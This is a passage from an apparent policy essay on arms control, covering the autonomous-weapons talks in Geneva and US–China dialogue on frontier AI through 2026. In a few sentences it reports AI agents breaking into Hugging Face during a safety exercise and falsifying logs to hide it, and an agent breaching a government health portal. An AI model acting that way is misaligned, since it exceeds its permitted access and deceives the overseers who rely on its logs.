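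They advise limiting what states do with such technologies rather than what they possess. States can check compliance with a rule against attacking satellites, for example, without inspecting the inside of a spacecraft. But other states can respond only after someone has broken the rule.

### Doubt about a rival's intentions

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that one kind of uncertainty can help states reach agreements, whereas these theories mostly treat uncertainty as a problem. She opens with a meeting in Miami on 10 September 1987, where President Reagan's advisers argued over how much verification the INF Treaty needed and whether the new leaders in Moscow meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the treaty that December, and Vaynman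 thinks their doubts probably made it possible.

Vaynman argues that the effect of upheaval depends on what a state believed about its rival beforehand. A state that was sure its rival would cheat had no reason to negotiate. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes it less sure. The rival may not have changed, but the state now sees some chance that a treaty would work, and it may take the risk if it can inspect closely. She calls this "risking". For a state that had trusted its rival to hold back without a written agreement, the same kind of upheaval is a reason to put the arrangement in writing and ask for regular reports, which she calls "hedging".

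Suppose an agreement on mutual restraint without inspections is worth 5 to a state if its rival complies and −10 if the rival cheats, while having no agreement is worth 0. Adding inspections lowers the value to 4 if the rival complies, because inspections cost money and reveal secrets, but it limits the loss from cheating to 3.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Restraint without inspection | Treaty with inspection |
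|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −8.5 | −2.3 |

A state that thinks its rival is unlikely to cheat does slightly better under an agreement without inspectors, and one that expects cheating does best with no agreement. Only a state whose expectations fall between these two has a reason to sign a treaty with inspections. It signs without trusting its rival, and may think cheating is as likely as not.

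Past violations need not prevent a new agreement. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the United States still negotiated and signed the INF Treaty. The two sides did not resolve the radar dispute until 1989. Egel and Vaynman also note that rivals have signed agreements in both tense and calm periods, so a government that waits for relations to improve may miss its chance to reach one.

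Upheaval can also destroy agreements, as when Japan left the naval treaties after its politics changed in the 1930s. Vaynman claims only that upheaval makes new agreements more likely on average. The INF Treaty illustrates her argument but doesn't prove it, because Gorbachev also had economic reasons to end the arms race. The United States might also have signed whether it was growing doubtful about him or convinced of his sincerity.

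Everyone in that Miami hotel knew what an intermediate-range missile could do, and their doubt was about the people in Moscow. Doubt about what a weapon is worth is a different problem, and a change of leader does not resolve it. Inspectors can find out whether a rival is building a weapon, but not how useful it will be in ten years. A state with this kind of doubt may need an agreement with a short term or a review clause, as well as inspectors.

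Uncertainty about whether a rival will cheat and uncertainty about a weapon's power can also have opposite effects on the chance of an agreement. A government that becomes less sure its rival will cheat finds an inspected treaty more attractive. But if it becomes less sure how powerful a new weapon might be, it has to guard against the worst case and will ask for more inspection, which the rival may be unable to allow.

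## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

When governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, opponents of a treaty could argue that nobody knew what these weapons would become. By 2026 armies were using much of the technology, and Russia, the United States and Israel still refused to negotiate binding rules. The talks are therefore a good test of whether uncertainty was the real reason for opposing a treaty.

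The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up autonomous weapons slowly. In 2013 they agreed only to an informal meeting of experts on the questions the technology raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Informal meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a proposal.

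### What the objectors were building

| State | Its argument up to 2021 | Its military work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | No working examples or agreed definition exist, and existing law is enough | A gun that picks out targets with a neural network (announced 2017); a robot tank tried in Syria (2018) |
| United States | A treaty is premature, and autonomy could spare civilians | A crewless ship (2016); software that searches drone footage (2017) |
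| Israel | States should keep an open mind about the benefits | The Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radars, on sale since the 1990s |
| India | A treaty is premature, and rules must not widen the technology gap between states | A defence AI council and project agency (2019) |
| China | States should ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, narrowly defined | A swarm test with 119 drones (2017) |

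Russia appealed to uncertainty most openly. In a working paper of November 2017, it told the experts that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the discussion. It accepted that states had banned some weapons in advance, but thought autonomous weapons were a much broader and far less understood class. Mahan had opposed a ban on gas shells in 1899 on similar grounds.

Whether working examples existed depended on the definition. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source without human approval, so it is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. Russia could be right that there were no working examples only if it meant something much more advanced. The lack of a definition therefore helped the objectors, who could say that negotiators had no clear subject while not counting the weapons they already had as autonomous.

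Russia's experience gives its claim some support. Its robot tank, the Uran-9, needed an operator, and in Syria the operators repeatedly lost contact with it. The technology was immature, but these failures also gave Russia a reason to want machines that could fight without a radio link.

The United States relied more on expected benefits. In a March 2018 paper, it described munitions that deactivate themselves, software that helps commanders notice civilians, and guidance that lets an army use fewer explosives. Under a ban, states would have given up these benefits before anyone could measure them. This is the option-value argument applied to protecting civilians, and Captain Crozier had argued much the same about steerable balloons. The benefits are plausible but far from certain, because guidance that helps a weapon avoid a school can also let an army attack many more targets in a day.

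At the CCW's review conference in December 2021, most states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States suggested spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct, but few states supported it. Human Rights Watch opposed voluntary measures, arguing that they would pave the way for widespread use of the weapons. The conference gave the experts ten days in 2022 to consider "possible measures".

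In 2023 the parties gave the experts their first three-year mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The parties wanted the work finished "preferably before the end of 2025", according to the Dutch government, whose ambassador chaired the group, but it took until September 2026.

### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 states that wanted new law on autonomous weapons in 2021, but added the note "on use only". China's proposed ban would have left states free to develop, make and stockpile the weapons.

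In a July 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It gave unacceptable weapons five basic characteristics: they are lethal, no human controls them at any point in the mission, nobody can stop them once they have started, they attack regardless of the circumstances or the target, and they can learn to do things their makers did not expect. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as humans keep control of them and can suspend them at any time, and the weapons can comply with the law of war.

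An army might send drones to search a valley, recognise tanks and destroy them without human approval. If an operator can call the drones back, they lack at least one of the five characteristics, so China could class them as acceptable. But the ability to recall them may be of little use in practice, because enemy jamming can cut the link and an attack can be over in seconds. A rival also couldn't tell from outside whether the software would respond to a recall command.

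Few armies would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked anything it met, so states would give up little by banning it, as with missiles fixed to the seabed. China's division resembles one that many treaty supporters favour, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but these supporters would ban much more. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit all unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that target people, The Straits Times reported in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The ICRC's rule would ban a drone that hunts soldiers even if it obeys a recall signal, while China's would probably allow it.

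### When the weapons appeared

In March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. The drones could attack without a data link to an operator, though the panel did not establish that they had done so. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides jammed each other's drones, and engineers responded with software that keeps a drone on its target after it loses contact with its operator. Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one, according to RBC-Ukraine, although manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike.

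Governments and experts disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. Brazil's delegate said in November 2026 that they were. Experts told the German agency DPA that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. They may be describing the same drones, because a drone that follows a tank chosen by its operator has considerable autonomy but does not select the target.

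Israel and the United States have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report. Software that proposes a target to an officer isn't an autonomous weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover it.

Russia opposed new restrictions throughout, but its argument changed as the technology spread. In 2017 it called the weapons too unfamiliar to ban, stressing the lack of working examples. In a 2024 working paper, it maintained that existing law fully applied and needed no adapting (Russian Federation, 2024). By September 2026 it was presenting the weapons as too useful to restrict. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting that Russia already saw big advantages in them and that they could reduce the harm of war (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High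 Contracting Parties to the Convention*, transcript).

The change was less complete elsewhere. The United States had argued since 2018 that autonomous weapons could be useful, and Israel had done so for longer. Russians also still say that a ban would be premature. Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Moscow feared rules for "killer robots" would cover highly automated systems it already has, so states should first agree on what they are regulating. Because this worry is about existing Russian systems, more information about the technology is unlikely to remove it.

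Ukraine is a counterexample. Few countries depend more on drones, but according to LB.ua it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. It may have expected the protocol to regulate its drones without banning them. Its position also carried little risk while Russia was sure to block the proposal.

### Votes in New York and declarations at the summits

The UN General Assembly has no consensus rule, so its votes show more clearly where states stand. The figures below are from its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member.

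| Resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The resolutions became more demanding. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General for a report, in 2024 they arranged consultations in New York, and in October 2026 they called for negotiations on rules. The five votes against the 2026 resolution came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, while China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. India, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, did not vote against this one.

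Russia objected even to the milder texts. In its *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), the Russian Foreign Ministry said Russia could not accept the resolution's aim. Russia has a veto in the CCW but not in the General Assembly, and it has since called discussion outside the CCW counterproductive.

States sometimes vote against a resolution even when they agree with its substance. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain and France voted no, although the United States had agreed with China a year earlier that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A broader resolution on military AI,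 which mainly arranged further talks in Geneva, passed by 167 votes to 5, and the United States, Russia and Israel again voted no.

States have also signed voluntary declarations at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not sign, and the organisers had not invited Russia. A similar number, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

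The United States turned against both the UN resolutions and the REAIM declarations after 2024. By then Donald Trump had returned to the presidency, while uncertainty about autonomous weapons had not increased. The UN resolutions had also become more demanding, which may partly explain the change at the UN. This is a weaker explanation for the US refusal to endorse the REAIM declaration in A Coruña, since that declaration was not binding.

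### The experts' text of September 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result monumental. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, which the group had been unable to do for years. It affirms that international humanitarian law applies and that complying with it requires "control and human judgment". The rest covers reducing risks and keeping people responsible for what the weapons do.

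To reach consensus, delegates removed passages from earlier drafts that called for the weapons to be reliable and predictable, and for armies to be able to trace afterwards how the weapons had behaved. They also dropped requirements for human approval before a weapon changes its own mission or targets, and for a new legal review after a weapon is modified. A software update can change what a drone recognises as a target, so the original legal review may no longer cover how the drone behaves.

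According to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had pressed for many of the changes. RBC-Ukraine wrote that their delegations spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegate told the preparatory meeting that the group had simply needed more time on some issues, including how to review modified weapons.

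Both camps found support in the text. Norway thought it was a sufficient basis for negotiations, which could settle what was missing. The ICRC's delegate said the experts had nothing left to discuss. India wanted the experts to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Israel stressed that the text left open what should follow. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and thought each state should choose its own forms of human control.

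### Five days in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, to be ready within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process that would produce non-binding guidelines.

Russia stopped the conference from adopting an agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, among them the European Union and campaign groups. It accused the EU of making political statements, and no other state backed its demand, according to IBTimes UK. In September, Russia had already accepted observers at the preparatory meeting only on the understanding that this set no precedent, according to the United Nations transcript of the opening session. Similar Russian objections had forced the parties to hold their whole 2024 meeting informally (Varella, 2024,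 *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

The delegates moved to closed informal talks. On the Thursday, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately, while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept. But neither government wanted a binding treaty.

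The objectors gave related reasons. Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian Foreign Ministry told the conference that existing law fully covered these weapons and did not need modernising. Kozyulin told Kommersant that the United States preferred to apply that law through testing, legal reviews and procedures for use. He said Israel argued that whether a weapon is lawful depends on the conditions of its use and the part people play, as well as on its autonomy.

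Several American allies stood in between. According to the Guardian, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement, but the American broadcaster NPR listed France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. France's own statements help explain the discrepancy. In September it said it could support a mandate to negotiate but would settle for one that everyone accepted, and in November it sought backing for a mixture of binding and non-binding measures.

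Reports of China's position conflict too. The Guardian counted it among the states that supported a protocol or were ready for one, a month after it had abstained in New York. In September its delegate had favoured new rules for emerging technologies and a mandate that all could accept. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, called China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China could remain ambiguous because Russia and the United States were already refusing a protocol.

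The conference ended at about five in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. They must again decide by consensus.

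Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding treaty was "still open". It goes further than earlier mandates. The parties asked experts to discuss questions in 2013, to consider measures in 2021 and to formulate elements in 2023, and now they have asked for an actual instrument. But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the objectors did not agree to anything that would require them to change a weapon.

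### Which limits the objectors would accept

None of the main proposals in Geneva was a short binding limit like the five-year ban on bombing from balloons, so the objectors did not face the clearest test of their motives. The proposed mandate to negotiate was still a test, because uncertainty about the weapons is a poor reason to refuse talks that commit a state to very little. Under the consensus rule, each objector could still have vetoed the resulting text. A state could also have declined to join the protocol, or joined and later left, as the protocol on blinding lasers allows.

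The objectors may have feared that treaty supporters could take a finished draft out of the CCW and adopt it elsewhere, as they did with their bans on land mines and cluster munitions. They may also have feared that a draft might stigmatize the weapons before it bound any state, as India's warning about stigma suggests.

The objectors were more willing to accept non-binding limits, though not always. The United States proposed a code of conduct in 2021 and guidelines in 2026, and all the objectors accepted the experts' text in September. The limits they accepted leave each government to judge its own conduct. The United States refused to sign the A Coruña declaration, which contained another set of voluntary principles.

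This record suggests that states resist limits more because they expect an advantage from autonomous weapons than because they are uncertain what the weapons will be able to do. An AFP report in The Straits Times described states that have the technology as reluctant to accept constraints. Russia also has a more immediate reason, because it is at war and would be giving up something it is already using. A limit that expired soon would not be much more attractive to a government that needs its drones now.

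Distrust could also produce these refusals. A rival can see a drone but not whether its software waits for permission to fire, so a binding rule might restrain only the states that obey it. If this were the main obstacle, one might expect the objectors to ask how compliance would be checked. Russia, the United States, India and Israel did not raise cheating or inspections in their statements on autonomous weapons at the September meeting. They may have kept quiet because asking for verification would invite inspectors into their own programmes, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, or they may never have got far enough to worry about compliance.

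### Delay and the law that already applies

Supporters of a treaty reply that waiting makes agreement harder. Magnus Løvold of the Lex International fund called this an "Oppenheimer moment" and warned that rules may be much harder to set once the weapons have spread. The history of airships and MIRVs supports him, but delay doesn't always prevent a ban. States outlawed chemical weapons decades after using them on a huge scale.

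The urgency also depends on how long a treaty would take. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states can negotiate one in 15 months, and she rejected the American five-year plan. Kozyulin, by contrast, thought that states had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 hastily under public pressure, and that it had little effect on the actual trade. If so, the reason may be membership more than haste, because Russia never signed the treaty and the United States never ratified it.

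The objectors' best argument is that existing law already forbids the worst uses, such as releasing a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. A new ban on such weapons would change little for governments that obey the law and would not stop those that ignore it.

The law is much less clear about how closely a person must control a weapon that can recognise targets reasonably well. An army might release a drone over a trench for ten minutes, or over a whole province for a week. In both cases the commander must take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but in the second the commander cannot know who will be there when the drone attacks. Two armies could set very different limits and each claim to be obeying the law. Saying that existing law applies doesn't settle who decides what it requires. Austria wants a protocol to prevent such differences in national interpretation, while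 Russia wants to leave the choice to each state.

If the experts fail again in 2028, supporters could turn to the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, has long regarded as an alternative. The 163 votes from October would be more than enough to start negotiations there, though many states that voted for talks might not join a treaty. Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with significant capabilities stayed out. Supporters of the 1997 mine ban treaty took the same risk, and five of Russia's neighbours have since left it.

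## The United States, China and limits on frontier AI, 2023–2026

The Geneva talks mostly concerned drones that armies already had. The United States and China have been discussing frontier AI, whose military value is much harder to estimate. To judge what it would lose by accepting a limit, a government has to guess what AI models will be able to do in several years, and such guesses have quickly become outdated.

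AI test scores can change greatly within months. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, released a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The best AI model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% the same day with extra software that OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A rival trying to judge the model would need to know what software was used with it.

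Other tests have become too easy. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, had already reached at least that level, so METR could tell that it was ahead of earlier models but not by how much.

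Forecasts of when general AI will arrive differ just as widely. In July 2026 forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from the institute's stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform about 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. But a government planning for 2032 will value a limit on AI very differently from one planning for 2050.

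States could correctly forecast what models can do and still not know how useful they would be in war. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Dodge and Hochberg, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026). Independent reviewers had checked only about 198 of them by hand. Each real flaw could let an attacker in until somebody repairs it. The model's military value therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders use it first, and how quickly the other side responds.

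### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese leaders seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel between the capitals. The two governments sent delegations to Geneva in May 2024 to follow up.

Four people who attended told the newspaper that the American delegation arrived with high hopes. It wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. Chinese officials dismissed the concern as academic and turned to American export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing regarded as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said that Beijing naturally views any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap".

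Sullivan's explanation is plausible, but the named witnesses are all American. Whatever they thought of runaway AI, Chinese officials also had a good reason to bring up export controls, because the controls were already limiting Chinese AI and did not apply equally to American companies. A government in that position might well ask about those controls before discussing new limits that would apply to both countries.

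Sullivan also thought the Chinese were less interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. As he saw it, they expected AI to spread through factories and other industries, so losing control of an extremely capable system seemed a remote risk to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that China was so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. He thought China was behind because it could not keep up, not because it had chosen a different goal.

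In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes much more than the decision to fire. For example, using AI to sort satellite warnings of a missile attack would break the broader rule, but not the narrower one if a person still decided how to respond.

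Neither government was known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself, so the promise, like the bans on orbiting bombs and seabed launchers, required them to give up little. Sullivan valued it mainly as a first step. He advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found the new team uninterested.

The new administration's public actions fit his account. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. In May the Commerce Department cancelled a Biden-era export rule for AI two days before it was due to take effect, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation. In July the administration published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. China published its own plan the same month and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims would include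 sharing technology.

### How Mythos revived the talks

Mythos changed the administration's attitude in the spring of 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited China in May, though they did not yet know what form it would take. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, still saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks on governing AI. He said they believed that the race would have a single winner and that the United States had to speed up to win it.

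Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. He did not mention restricting either country's models.

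A commentary from Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, welcomed the meeting for bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and described the long-term prospects for cooperation as promising. This view of the talks is much warmer than Sullivan's remark about a trap would suggest, although it is much easier to welcome talks than limits on AI.

AI systems then caused incidents that such a channel might handle. Nearly 700 agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. The agents ran on OpenAI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide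 whether it was an accident or an attack.

### A dialogue and a telephone line

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked with Chinese officials on a channel for reporting AI incidents the weekend before the September summit in Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) called that weekend's exchanges candid and constructive. On 25 September the White House announced the channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits and meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what each would tell the other.

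The United States and China did not agree to any limit on building, testing or using AI. Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not propose that either country hold back a model that failed.

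Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second promise is narrower, since a drone that attacks a truck without its operator's approval would break the first but probably not the second. The leaders more likely meant the narrower promise, because American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on such drones that week.

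China's account was vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That wording is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm a specific promise about military decisions. The governments left the understanding out of their written statements after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. They also had not explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

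Trump's remarks add to the confusion. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The same day he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The two views would be consistent if he wanted each country to set its own rules, but such rules would not be a reciprocal limit.

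It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met by November, as the two sides had planned. The leaders discussed AI, but their meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade and Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent described an understanding between the leaders but reported no results from a separate session of officials. Specialists had expected little more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the most realistic aim was to start talking about how each country saw the risks.

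### The reasoning of the side that is ahead

Trump has said with unusual openness that he resists limits because he wants to keep the American lead. Governments often say instead that a technology is too immature to regulate, as Russia did about autonomous weapons. Like Trump, Bessent wanted to keep the lead, arguing in November that it was American laboratories' best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

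The administration does restrict AI when it thinks doing so protects that lead. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew them from public release, according to Dodge and Hochberg. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. Washington can impose these measures alone and lift them whenever it likes, whereas a treaty would also bind American companies and give China a say in changing the terms.

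How long the lead will last is much less certain. In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion, the Los Angeles Times reported. But in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model that it reportedly trained for under $6 million, much less than investors expected. The American chipmaker Nvidia then lost about $589 billion of its market value in one day.

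American officials reply that Chinese companies copy American models. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If the accusation is correct, distillation helps explain how China keeps up, but it also weakens the case for relying on an American lead. An advantage that a rival can copy cheaply may not last long enough to justify refusing a limit. Nixon similarly relied on a lead in MIRVs, and the Soviet Union was deploying its own within about four years.

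### The reasoning of the side that is behind

A state that expects to stay behind should usually want a limit more than its rival does. In the earlier example, State B expected to lose 2.8 by waiting and nothing under a permanent ban. China has not pressed the United States for such a ban, possibly because it expects to catch up. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

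Chinese engineers may be less hopeful. Remler said that many had been impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some heads of leading Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up with their American competitors, which they blamed on a shortage of computing power. Bessent also thought China was probably many years behind in chips, but he said it was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing its own.

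These reports may be consistent, because a laboratory director worries about next year's chips, while a government may be planning for a decade in which its own factories supply them. A laboratory that wants more state money also has a reason to stress how far behind it is.

Chinese leaders' public statements support the idea that they fear being permanently second. Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He was also appealing to developing countries, which he offered to help with AI. Even so, he consistently paired calls for rules with calls for access to the technology. China's 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons had likewise left states free to develop such weapons.

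Whether a limit helps the leader or the follower depends on how negotiators write it. In a hypothetical case where American companies can put ten units of computing power into a model and Chinese companies two, a freeze at present levels would keep the American advantage at five to one. An equal ceiling of ten units would hold American companies where they are while Chinese companies caught up. Each government therefore has reason to distrust the version that favors the other.

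US export controls on chips make it harder to agree on a ceiling for frontier AI. China could ask for more chips in return for accepting an unfavourable ceiling, much as Japan obtained limits on Pacific bases in 1922, but the chips would directly strengthen Chinese AI. If the United States kept the controls during an agreement, China might lack the chips to reach the ceiling it had accepted.

### The argument that China would exploit an agreement

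Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because a treaty would give it time to catch up in advanced models and the hardware that runs them. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not.

Their fear of cheating is reasonable. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then spent years expanding its germ weapons programme, and an AI programme might be even easier to hide. But their direct evidence about China mostly concerns trade agreements, where a government can favour its own companies without risking a military response. They also compare China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors had imposed. Neither comparison is a good guide to how China would treat a limit that it had negotiated and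 that its rival could verify by inspection.

They reply that inspection is almost impossible. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning, draft a fraudulent email at noon and help design a protein that evening, and nothing about it changes that an inspector could see. They argue that nobody can inspect or cap what the two countries are really competing over, such as computing time, engineers and electricity. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section of the article that contains this argument, and that they edited it.)

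The argument is strong against limits on how a state uses AI but much weaker against limits on the size of its AI projects. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want the United States to hold China back by controlling chip-making tools and other industrial bottlenecks. A government that can identify these bottlenecks well enough to control them can probably also estimate some of what its rival has. The estimate would miss smuggled chips and could not show what a data centre was doing, but it would still help check compliance with a limit on very large projects.

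Their claim that China wants limits also appears to conflict with Sullivan's claim that it sees them as a trap. Both claims can be true if they refer to different limits. China may welcome rules that slow American companies or spread their technology, but reject a freeze that keeps it behind. Dodge and Hochberg's main historical warning is about sharing technology. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme of 1953 spread civilian nuclear expertise, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. That is a good reason to be careful with China's proposed cooperation organisation, but it has little relevance to a cap under which nobody shares technology.

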